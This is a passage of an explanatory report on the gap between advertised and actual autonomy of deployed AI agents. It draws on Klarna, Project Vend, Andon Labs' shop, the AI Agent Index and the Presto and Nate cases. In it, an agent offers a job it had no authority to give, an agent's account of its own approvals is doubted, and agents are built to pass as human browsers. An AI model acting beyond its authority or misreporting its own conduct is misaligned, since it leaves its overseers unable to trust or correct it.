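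Some of these limits are more reliable than others. Ordinary software enforces the cap and the identity check, but the model has to interpret the list of topics and the policy pages. The agent could still tell the sofa's owner that she will get 640 euros and her lost wages. The refund tool would block the payment, but the shop might still owe her money, as Air Canada did after its chatbot gave Moffatt the wrong rule. The shop could reduce this risk by having ordinary software write any sentence that mentions an amount, after the refund has gone through.

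### Klarna's assistant

Klarna, a Swedish bank and payments company, has one of the best-known customer service agents. In February 2024, Klarna announced that the assistant had handled 2.3 million chats in its first month, two-thirds of the total, and resolved them in under two minutes on average, according to CX Dive. Klarna also said the assistant, which runs on OpenAI's models, was doing the work of 700 full-time employees, according to Fortune (2024). At that speed and volume, employees were probably not approving the replies.

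Klarna's figures suggest that many of these chats were simple. If 700 people had handled 2.3 million chats in a month, each would have handled about 156 per working day, or one every three minutes. Employees sometimes handle several chats at once, but they would struggle to sustain that pace on complicated disputes.

In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had given too much weight to cost when it organised customer service, and that the result was "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). He wanted customers always to be able to reach a person. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* describes a trial in which remote workers log in when they want to work, as Uber drivers do. Klarna hoped these workers would eventually replace the few thousand people who worked for it through contractors.

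CX Dive reports that the assistant was still handling two-thirds of enquiries, the same share as in its first month, and that Klarna credited it with 25% fewer repeat problems. The company was mainly changing who handled the other third. Those enquiries seem to have been much harder. If the number of chats hadn't changed and 3,000 people handled those enquiries, each person had about 380 a month, compared with nearly 3,300 for each of the 700 employees in Klarna's comparison. This is only a rough indication, because the contractors may have answered phone calls and emails too.

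Klarna has kept using the assistant since then. By early 2026, the company said the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time employees, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. The increase from 700 could be due to more customers, a more capable assistant, or both. Sacra also reports that Siemiatkowski planned to use people for VIP service and AI for the easy questions.

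Klarna shows that a company can let an agent talk to millions of customers without approval and keep doing so for years. It doesn't show that the agent planned freely or made expensive decisions. All of these figures measure conversations, and a customer who asks when her next payment is due counts as much as one who disputes a 900-euro purchase. (How many conversations an agent resolves is also a sales measure, which makes it a poor guide to autonomy.)

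### Project Vend

An agent with much more freedom ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the experiment, which the company did with Andon Labs, a firm that evaluates AI safety. The agent, a version of Claude nicknamed Claudius, sold snacks and other goods to staff from a fridge and some baskets.

Claudius, the agent running the shop, sold to real customers, but its dealings with suppliers were sandboxed. Anthropic explains that the agent's email tool couldn't send real emails, and that Andon Labs posed as the wholesaler without telling it. The trouble came from its sales to real customers. Employees talked Claudius into selling them tungsten cubes at a heavy loss, and the shop lost money overall.

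Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (December 2025) reports much better results. Claudius ran on newer models, could see what it had paid for its stock, and had opened machines in New York and London. The shop had largely stopped having weeks with a loss. One of the most effective changes was a fixed procedure that made Claudius look up prices and delivery times before it answered a request for a new product. The shop did better partly because Anthropic had made the agent's work more structured.

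Claudius could browse suppliers' websites, but Anthropic deliberately gave it no way to pay, so that it had to check with a person before buying anything.

For other decisions, Anthropic tried using a second agent as the approver, a manager called Seymour Cash that ran on the same model as Claudius. Cash refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but granted about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have become profitable despite Cash's management. In the review formula, Cash had a low detection rate because it shared many of Claudius's blind spots.

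Some of the remaining mistakes were commitments that no refund cap would have stopped. Claudius and Cash were ready to agree a price for onions months before delivery, until an employee told them that a US law from 1958 bans such contracts. Claudius also offered an employee a job guarding the fridge for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire anyone. Anthropic says the agents still needed a lot of human help, including to get out of situations like these.

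### Agents that run a shop and a café

Andon Labs has since given agents real money to spend. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) compares Luna's role to a chief executive's.

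It isn't clear how closely people check Luna's decisions. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who wrote that Luna needs people to "rubber stamp" any decision it makes. But *On Running a Real Business*, an account written in Luna's name, says that no human gave prior approval for its orders of tinned seafood and greeting cards, its deals with artists or its changes to staff schedules. An agent's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, as the database deletions showed. Both descriptions could be partly right if people approve the important decisions and leave the routine ones to Luna.

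People made the decision when an employee's job was at stake. Luna had written an attendance policy, then lost track of it while one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the policy and assess whether the worker was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Andon Labs also employs the staff itself and guarantees their pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone.

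Hiring seems to have involved less supervision. Fortune (2026) reports that when Andon Labs' café needed a barista, the lead agent autonomously advertised the job, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers.

Of the cases so far, these two businesses come closest to the full combination. Their agents plan freely, deal with suppliers and job applicants, and seem to make at least some decisions without a human check. But Andon Labs runs them as experiments and can afford to lose the money. By September, Luna's $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that the café gets fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days the agent's model costs at least as much as the café takes in.

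The losses give other companies little reason to copy the arrangement, though they don't prove that autonomy was the problem, since many new shops run by people lose money too. The full combination could still become more common if many businesses use Pion, an Andon Labs platform that gives agents access to email, phone and banking. Slashdot reports that Andon Labs announced in September that it was opening Pion to outside businesses as a research preview with a waiting list.

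### Agents that buy things for customers

Companies that offer shopping agents to the public still require a person to approve purchases. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet in November 2026 for some US subscribers to its Pro plan. *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Wallet With Face ID Approval for Agent Purchases* (Levytam, 2026) reports that agents can pay with a substitute card number, but the user has to approve each purchase. This approval requirement puts the agents at level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale.

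Klarna announced its own assistant for purchases, returns and bookings a few days later. Its press release, *Von Rücksendungen bis hin zu Restaurantreservierungen* (2026), promises that customers keep full control at all times, and the assistant drafts email replies for them to approve. EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group* (2026) reports that only a small group of early users has access. Klarna introduced these new powers cautiously even though its support assistant had by then been answering customers for more than two and a half years.

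Approval here protects the customer more than the company. If an agent buys the wrong sofa through ChatGPT Wallet, the shop still gets paid, but the customer has to send the sofa back. The organisations the OECD interviewed also commonly required approval for payments, so people seem to make this decision themselves whether the money belongs to a company or a customer.

Users can give an agent a small budget instead of approving each purchase. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded belongings on behalf of the company's staff. One agent wrote that its user had allowed it to buy itself a gift for under $5, and it offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) notes that the participants were employees who had volunteered, so the experiment is weak evidence of what strangers would let an agent spend.

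### Widening the limits

A good record is an obvious reason to give an agent more freedom. Suppose the shop's agent handles 8,000 of the 10,000 monthly requests and transfers the rest to employees. It makes mistakes on 0.5% of the requests it handles, or 40 a month. The manager decides to let it handle everything, and expects the extra 2,000 requests to add about ten mistakes.

But the agent has only handled easy requests, because its limits sent the hard ones to employees. If it gets 15% of the hard ones wrong, it will make 300 extra mistakes a month, thirty times as many as the manager expected. These mistakes will also cost more on average, since the cap had kept expensive refunds away from the agent. The manager couldn't have learned this from a longer record of easy requests. Klarna would have the same problem if it used its assistant's results on simple questions to predict how the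 assistant would handle disputes.

The shop could learn more from a trial on the requests the agent now transfers. For a month, the agent would draft a decision on each one, while an employee would still make the actual decision without seeing the draft. After 200 requests, the shop would have found about 30 bad drafts, and none would have cost it anything. It could then raise the cap for the types of request the agent handled well, perhaps to 100 euros at first, and keep sending the others to employees.

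Drafts can't show how customers will behave once the agent's limits change. A 50-euro refund is hardly worth a false claim, but a tool that pays 500 euros will attract professional fraudsters. The old requests would then be a poor sample of the new ones, even if the shop had tested every type of old request.

Project Vend had a similar problem. Anthropic says Claudius's results improved partly because employees had grown tired of pressing it for discounts. Because employees were trying to trick the agent less often, the company handed control of Claudius to Wall Street Journal reporters and let them test the versions from both phases. The reporters soon found ways to get goods for free, and according to Slashdot, they talked the machine out of its entire stock. Claudius's earlier results had depended partly on who its customers were. A shop that widens its agent's limits can't choose its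 customers, so it also needs to test how the agent handles people who try to cheat it.

### The claim that survives

Companies let agents deal with customers unchecked on a large scale, so it isn't rare for agents to affect outsiders without approval. But outside experiments whose owners can afford the losses, agents rarely decide for themselves what to do and then commit a company to something expensive or hard to undo before a person has checked it. Customer service agents are seldom meant to make such commitments, and their developers fix what they can do and how much they can pay out. They can still make one by accident, because even an agent that can't spend money can make a promise that its company has to keep.

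## Why advertised autonomy differs from actual autonomy

HubSpot sells software for managing customer relationships. Its *Breeze Agents* advertises AI agents that handle "complex activities requiring decision-making", but by default a person must approve an agent's actions. The advertisement describes what the product can do, which is more than a newly set up agent does without approval unless somebody changes that setting.

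### Four meanings of autonomy

A vendor that calls its agent autonomous may mean any of four things. Tested autonomy is how much a model completes alone on evaluation tasks, such as those METR uses to estimate time horizons. Permitted autonomy is the most freedom a product's settings allow. Default autonomy is what an agent has if nobody changes those settings. Actual autonomy is what it has in a particular company, once the company has chosen its settings and its employees use them routinely.

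In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) used HubSpot's agents as a case study and rated them on the five-level scale from Feng and colleagues. They found a different answer for each meaning.

| Kind of autonomy | HubSpot's Breeze agents |
|---|---|
| Tested | The agents run on OpenAI's models, but a test of one of those models doesn't cover HubSpot's instructions and tools |
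| Permitted | Level 5, because an event such as a change in the data can start an agent that then works without approval |
| Default | About level 4, because actions need approval |
| Actual | Anything up to level 5, depending on the customer |

Suppose two shops read the same advertisement and buy the same agent to correct customers' records after a return. In one shop, an employee approves each correction. The other shop sets the agent to start whenever a parcel arrives at the warehouse, and nobody reviews its changes. The first shop's agent works at level 4 and the second's at level 5.

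Vendors can easily quote tested or permitted autonomy, because neither depends on the customer. Even an accurate claim of this kind will usually exceed actual autonomy. The deployment overhang discussed earlier is roughly the difference between tested and actual autonomy. Actual autonomy is the hardest of the four to determine. Anthropic could publish figures on how often people let Claude Code run without approval because it has access to its own product's records. Staufer and colleagues point out that on a platform like HubSpot's, neither the vendor nor the customer has full information, because the vendor can't foresee every use and the customer can't inspect the model.

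### What the AI Agent Index rated

Staufer and colleagues documented 30 widely used products as they stood at the end of 2025. They filled in 45 fields for each, including its autonomy, its approval settings and what its developer had published about safety.

| Type of product | Number | Typical level | Safety fields with no public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | 1 to 3 | 44% |
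| Agents that operate a web browser | 5 | 4 to 5 | 60% |
| Platforms for building business agents | 13 | 1 to 2 during design, 3 to 5 once running | 66% |

Chat assistants get low autonomy ratings because they usually carry out one set of actions and then wait for the next message. But a single product can cover much of the scale. ChatGPT's agent mode ranges from level 2 to level 4, and ChatGPT also answers ordinary questions at level 1 in the same chat window. Users may not realise which requests will make it act on a website, though it asks for approval before sensitive steps such as paying.

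Browser agents tend to work through a whole task once instructed. Two of the five, Perplexity's Comet and an agent from the company Browser Use, give the user no easy way to step in before they finish.

The two ratings for business platforms describe design and operation separately. During design, an employee decides what will start the agent, which tools it can use and what it must not do, sometimes with an AI assistant's help. Once the agent is running, a new email or a changed record can start it, and it may finish the job without human involvement. People therefore exercise much of their control during design, as in the structured workflows used by most of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed. An agent at level 5 on such a platform can still follow a sequence that an employee laid out, so a high level doesn't imply that the agent plans its own steps.

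The split is sometimes narrower. The AI Agent Index's *Zapier Agents* page rates agents on the automation platform Zapier at autonomy levels 1 to 3 during design and 3 to 4 in operation. They run in the background but contact the user when something blocks them or an instruction is unclear.

Staufer and colleagues based the Index's ratings on public documents, demonstrations and interfaces, and did not test how the agents behave. For platforms, they assessed the most capable agent a customer could readily set up. The ratings are therefore closest to permitted autonomy and can't show how many customers run anything at level 5. The selection also favours autonomous products, because a product had to reach at least level 2 to be included. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

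For 25 of the 30 products, Staufer and colleagues found no published results from the developer's own safety tests, and for 23 they found no information about outside testing. Some developers may have run tests without publishing the results, or shared them privately with large customers. But buyers usually can't tell from public material alone how safely a product works at its advertised level of autonomy. In the table, developers publish the least about safety for the types of product with the highest autonomy levels.

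A security company tested HubSpot's agents by trying to break into the system, but HubSpot published neither the method nor the results, and such a test wouldn't measure how reliably an agent finishes its work. HubSpot's is also one of four products for which Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop a running agent, although an emergency off switch is the one control that level 5 requires. The researchers describe the agents' focus on a company's internal databases and tools as a "natural sandbox". This limits the harm to outsiders, but a company's customer database is a live system, and an agent that merges two customers' records by mistake damages real data.

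### Relabelled software

Some products sold as agents are rebranded assistants, chatbots and other automation that lack substantial agentic abilities, a practice the research and advisory company Gartner (2025) calls agent washing. In June 2025, Gartner estimated that of the thousands of vendors claiming to sell agentic AI, only about 130 actually did.

If "thousands" means 3,000, about 4% of vendors sold real agents. But Gartner didn't explain in its announcement how it counted vendors or what they needed to qualify. Gartner also sells advice to technology buyers, who need more advice if they can't trust most vendors. The estimate is almost a year and a half old, and adding tools to a language model has become much easier since then. Gartner also counted vendors rather than sales. If most customers buy from a few large companies with real agents, many vendors could be selling relabelled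 products that few customers use.

Agent washing can exaggerate what a product is able to do without exaggerating how little a person is involved. Suppose a shop has an old chatbot that matches customers' questions to 40 prepared answers. Its vendor adds a language model that rewords the answers and sells it as an autonomous agent. The chatbot does answer customers without human approval, as it always did, but the new name wrongly suggests that it can look up an order, choose between a refund and a replacement, and carry out the decision.

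The entry requirements for the AI Agent Index are a practical way to check a vendor's claim that a product is an agent. An agent had to be able to choose its own tools, change something outside the conversation, and make at least three tool calls in a row from a general instruction. The old chatbot would fail all three requirements. They are less useful for deciding whether to buy, because an agent with a narrow job could fail one or two and still be useful.

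Customer disappointment is limited evidence of agent washing, because an agent can work entirely alone and still fail to increase sales. Gartner (2025) reported that 45% of marketing technology leaders who were testing or using agents thought vendors' agents fell short of the promised business performance. Half of the leaders surveyed also said their own organisations lacked the technology and data needed to deploy agents, which may account for some of the shortfall.

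Cancelled projects have similar problems as evidence. Gartner predicts that organisations will cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or inadequate risk controls. A real agent could fail for any of these reasons. According to DIGITAL X's *エージェント型AIプロジェクトは2027年末までに4割が中止、ガートナーが説く回避策* (2026), an analyst at Gartner's Japanese branch repeated the prediction in August 2026. He advised companies to use agents only where they can expect a reliable return and tolerate a malfunction, and to run them in a sandbox with data backups. An agent used this way would have much less freedom than a typical advertisement implies.

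### Resolution rates

Vendors of customer service agents often quote a resolution rate, the share of conversations the agent settles without an employee. The figure depends heavily on what counts as settled.

Suppose 1,000 customers write to the online shop's agent in a week. The agent solves 600 of their problems and transfers 200 customers to employees, and the other 200 give up. The vendor can report a resolution rate of 80% if it counts every conversation that never reached an employee as resolved, or 60% if it counts only customers who got what they needed. It could raise the first figure to 90% by hiding the transfer button so that half of the customers who would have used it give up, even though no more customers would get help.

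The shop could get a better figure by counting how many customers write again about the same problem, as Klarna did, or by phoning a random sample of customers. Neither method is perfect, because some customers who give up buy from another shop next time.

### Presto's hidden order takers

An autonomy rate can also mislead by leaving out people who do some of the work. Presto Automation, a US restaurant technology company, sold Presto Voice, a system that took spoken orders at fast-food drive-throughs. The company told investors that the system had a "non-intervention" rate above 95%. *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains that this rate counted only interventions by restaurant staff.

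In the first version of Presto's own technology, introduced in September 2022, software turned the driver's speech into text. Workers elsewhere, mainly in the Philippines and India, read the text and entered every order, and the software then read a confirmation aloud. In January 2023, one Presto executive objected that the company was quoting its figures to investors without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto began testing a more advanced version in June 2023, but workers still entered about 70% of the orders it received.

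Some of Presto's restaurants used another company's technology, and Presto quoted completion rates of 95% to 99% for those restaurants. The SEC faulted Presto for not disclosing whose technology had achieved the rates. The SEC didn't establish how much human help that technology needed, so the case doesn't show that every order Presto advertised as automated involved a worker.

The non-intervention rate was a reasonable measure for a restaurant manager, who wants to know how often her staff have to leave the kitchen to take an order. It misled investors, who read it as a measure of automation. Feng and colleagues' scale can mislead in the same way because it rates an agent by its user's role. On that scale, the system looks highly autonomous because the restaurant's staff didn't have to step in for most orders, even though a worker thousands of kilometres away typed in each item.

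Presto settled the case in January 2025 without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC (2025) ordered the company to stop violating the securities laws but imposed no civil penalty, citing Presto's cooperation and the changes it had made.

### The case against Nate's founder

The allegations about Nate, a US shopping app, are more serious, but no court has yet ruled on them. Nate said its AI could complete a purchase on any shopping website after a single tap. *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, summarises the April 2025 indictment of its founder, Albert Saniger. Prosecutors allege that the app's real automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre placed the orders by hand.

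Prosecutors say Saniger raised more than $40 million, partly through his claims about AI. The SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025), which announces a parallel civil suit, gives the amount as over $42 million. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026), a law firm's note to its clients, adds that Saniger allegedly claimed success rates of 93% to 97%. He also allegedly prioritized investors' orders so that the app would seem to work smoothly. An investor who tried the app would then have been misled by a real purchase, which is harder to see through than a misleading statistic.

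Saniger pleaded not guilty, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (December 2025). In June 2026, Quinn Emanuel said the criminal case was still in its early stages, with a status conference set for 5 November. The firm considers it the first case about AI claims to head towards trial rather than settlement. A verdict would therefore show more clearly than Presto's settlement how far a company can go in calling its product automated.

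Both companies made the disputed claims before today's agents existed, so the cases show how vendors can hide human labour but not how often they do it now. Current models can fill in many checkout forms for less than a worker would cost, so vendors are probably less tempted to use people for easy jobs, though they may still use them for hard ones. Using people isn't dishonest if the customer knows, and it may improve the product. But a buyer who doesn't know will misjudge how much it will cost to grow, since twice as many orders may need twice as many workers, and won't know who can read her customers' addresses.

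### Demonstrations and first-time users

A demonstration can mislead even if nobody fakes anything. Suppose an agent succeeds in 30% of attempts at a task, and its vendor records ten attempts. There is a 97% chance that at least one succeeds, and the vendor can publish that one. For a customer who tried the same task, the agent would fail 70% of the time. The vendor can also choose the task, and will naturally choose one that suits the product.

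Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, compared how AI agents are advertised with what happens when ordinary people try them. They first reviewed the marketing of 102 products sold to the general public as AI agents. The advertised uses fell into three groups: operating other software for the user, creating things such as slides and websites, and researching or recommending. They wanted to see how the industry uses the word "agent", so they did not require a product to really be one, and some were closer to ordinary recommendation software.

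They then asked 31 people who had never used an agent to try Manus, a general-purpose agent, and OpenAI's Operator. Each person had 20 minutes for each of two tasks, taken from a set of three: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. Participants thought aloud while they worked, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards.

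Most participants completed their tasks reasonably well, and many were impressed. One said that making her slides herself would have taken weeks. On a standard usability questionnaire scored out of 100, Operator averaged 89 for holiday planning and Manus averaged 91 for slides. But Shome and colleagues had picked tasks they already knew the agents could do, so these results are close to the best a new user could expect.

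Even so, 14 of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error. When Operator tried to make slides, presentation websites often blocked it, possibly because they had detected that it was a bot. It then froze without an error message, and some participants blamed their own computers. At other times, it asked participants to take over and sign in to Google Slides. Some thought they were supposed to make the slides themselves, and one complained that it was "throwing the job back at me".

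Shome and colleagues grouped the difficulties into five barriers. Participants didn't know what the agents could do or how much to tell them. They were expected to trust the agents, for example with passwords, before the agents had proved reliable. The agents didn't adapt to how closely each person wanted to be involved, and they produced long logs that were hard to read. They also didn't detect when they were stuck or lacked information, and Manus recommended courses that didn't exist.

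Third parties can also limit an agent's autonomy, as the blocked websites illustrate, and this has little to do with exaggeration or cautious buyers. A third party can refuse to deal with an agent even if the agent can complete the task and its user is happy to let it. A demonstration filmed on a website that accepts the agent won't show this.

The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether participants would have done better without an agent. Its participants were beginners, and some of their confusion would fade with practice. OpenAI has since built Operator into ChatGPT's agent mode, and newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes, but websites may still block agents.

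### Expected and realised gains

Most buyers care about advertised autonomy because they expect it to save time. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reviews trials that compared expected with measured gains in programming and medicine, and finds that expectations were usually too high.

METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in software they already knew well, with AI allowed on a random selection of the tasks. The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

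Lobentanzer attributes the slowdown to the time programmers spent reviewing, debugging and integrating the AI's code. The same work makes organisations slow to let agents run unsupervised. The slowdown also suggests that vendors can't treat user satisfaction as evidence of time saved, since these programmers were satisfied and wrongly believed the AI had saved them time.

A trial of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot had the opposite result, with programmers who had the assistant finishing 56% faster than those who didn't. But everyone in that trial did the same small, self-contained task, writing a simple web server. A vendor could quote this figure accurately, and a team with ten years of complicated code could still end up slower with the assistant. Participants' experience probably also explains part of the difference between the trials, because Copilot helped less experienced programmers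 more.

Lobentanzer looked at software that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. Microsoft advertised that its product, DAX, saved an average of five minutes per patient. A randomised trial with 238 physicians found that DAX had no statistically significant effect on the time they spent writing notes, while a competing product, Nabla, cut it by 9.5%. Microsoft's five minutes may cover more than writing notes, so comparing that figure with the trial result is a little unfair to the company.

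Doctors in the trial used the software in only about a third of visits. Even if it saved five minutes each time, the average saving over all visits would have been under two minutes. The software may work exactly as its vendor described, but its benefit was smaller because doctors used it less often than they could have. HubSpot's customers similarly use less autonomy than its level 5 permits.

These trials measured time and accuracy, not autonomy, and most of the tools left a person in charge. They are better evidence of how much effort checking takes than of what an agent can do alone.

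METR's trial found that AI tools from early 2025 slowed programmers by 19%, but that is probably a poor estimate for a programmer using AI at the end of 2026, because time horizons have become much longer since then. A new trial would still be needed to confirm this, since time horizons don't measure how much time a person saves. The finding that people misjudge their own time savings may have held up better, since it depends less on how good the tool is.

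### Unused and understated autonomy

A vendor's claims about its product can be accurate even when hardly any customers use it as advertised. For example, an agent may be able to safely answer every email in a shop's inbox, but the shop's owner may still prefer to read each reply before it goes out. HubSpot's default setting suggests that HubSpot expects many customers to start this way.

Fortune's *Agentic AI moves beyond hype but true autonomy is still a ways* (2025) describes software for estate agents from the property company Zillow. The software starts with small jobs, such as summarising a call or drafting a message for them to edit, and over time takes on more, such as booking a viewing. Nicholas Stevens, a vice president at Zillow, said that this progress depends on users' trust as well as on the technology, and that many prefer to review the software's work at first. Stevens has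 an interest in this explanation, because it implies that customers are limiting the product. But it fits the way Claude Code's users gradually stopped approving each action.

Companies also have reasons to make their agents seem less autonomous than they are. Staufer and colleagues found that 21 of the 30 products had no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with AI. Six sent websites much the same identification as an ordinary Chrome browser and used home or local internet connections, which makes their visits look like a person's. Browser Use advertises that its agent browses "like a human". A vendor may therefore stress an agent's independence to customers while making it hard for websites to detect.

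Perplexity's Comet is among the most autonomous products in the Index, at levels 4 to 5. Yet Perplexity argues that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch a web page for someone, so they needn't obey the instructions websites publish for automated visitors. The comparison has some basis, since a person did ask for the page, but it makes the agent sound like an extension of its user. The Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity's assistant the same way when it ruled that the customer had accessed Amazon's computers. Vendors now have a legal reason to describe their agents this way.

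Regulation could create a similar incentive. When the EU's oversight rule takes effect, a company with a high-risk system will want to show that people control it, and may point to an approval button that its employees press without reading what they are approving. A regulator would find this hard to detect from records alone. Advertisements can therefore overstate an agent's autonomy while compliance documents understate it.

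### Questions that reveal the actual level

Someone who wants to know how autonomous a deployed agent is should ask about the deployment rather than the product. A buyer could ask the following questions when visiting one of the vendor's existing customers, and a manager could ask them about her own company's agent.

| Question | What the answer can reveal |
|---|---|
| What starts the agent, and who chose its sequence of tasks? | Whether it plans for itself or follows a workflow that somebody designed |
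| Which actions can it complete without consent under the current settings? | Whether the company uses the freedom that the product permits |
| Who else works on its jobs, including the vendor's staff and contractors? | Hidden human labour |
| What happens to the requests it doesn't finish? | Whether the success rate includes people who gave up |
| How long does a reviewer spend on each piece of work, and how many planted errors does she find? | Whether approval or review checks anything |
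| What is the most expensive thing it can do before anyone notices? | Whether its freedom extends to actions that matter |
| Which jobs would it still finish if every person involved went home for a day? | Its actual autonomy |

The last question is the most direct because answering it means removing employees, reviewers and hidden workers at once. Few companies could do that, but they can get a similar answer by tracing everyone who worked on each of 100 randomly chosen recent requests.

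Suppose the online shop does this and finds that the agent transferred 20 of the 100 customers to employees and another 20 gave up. The agent solved the other 60 problems, but an employee approved the refund in 15 of those cases, and one of the vendor's contractors corrected the reply in 5 others. The agent therefore completed 40 requests alone, while the vendor could truthfully advertise that 80% never reached the shop's customer service team. With a sample of 100, the true share could plausibly be from about 30% to 50%, still far below 80%. The shop should also check what the 40 requests were about, because if nearly all were questions about when a parcel would arrive, the agent has full autonomy in answering delivery questions but very little in handling money.
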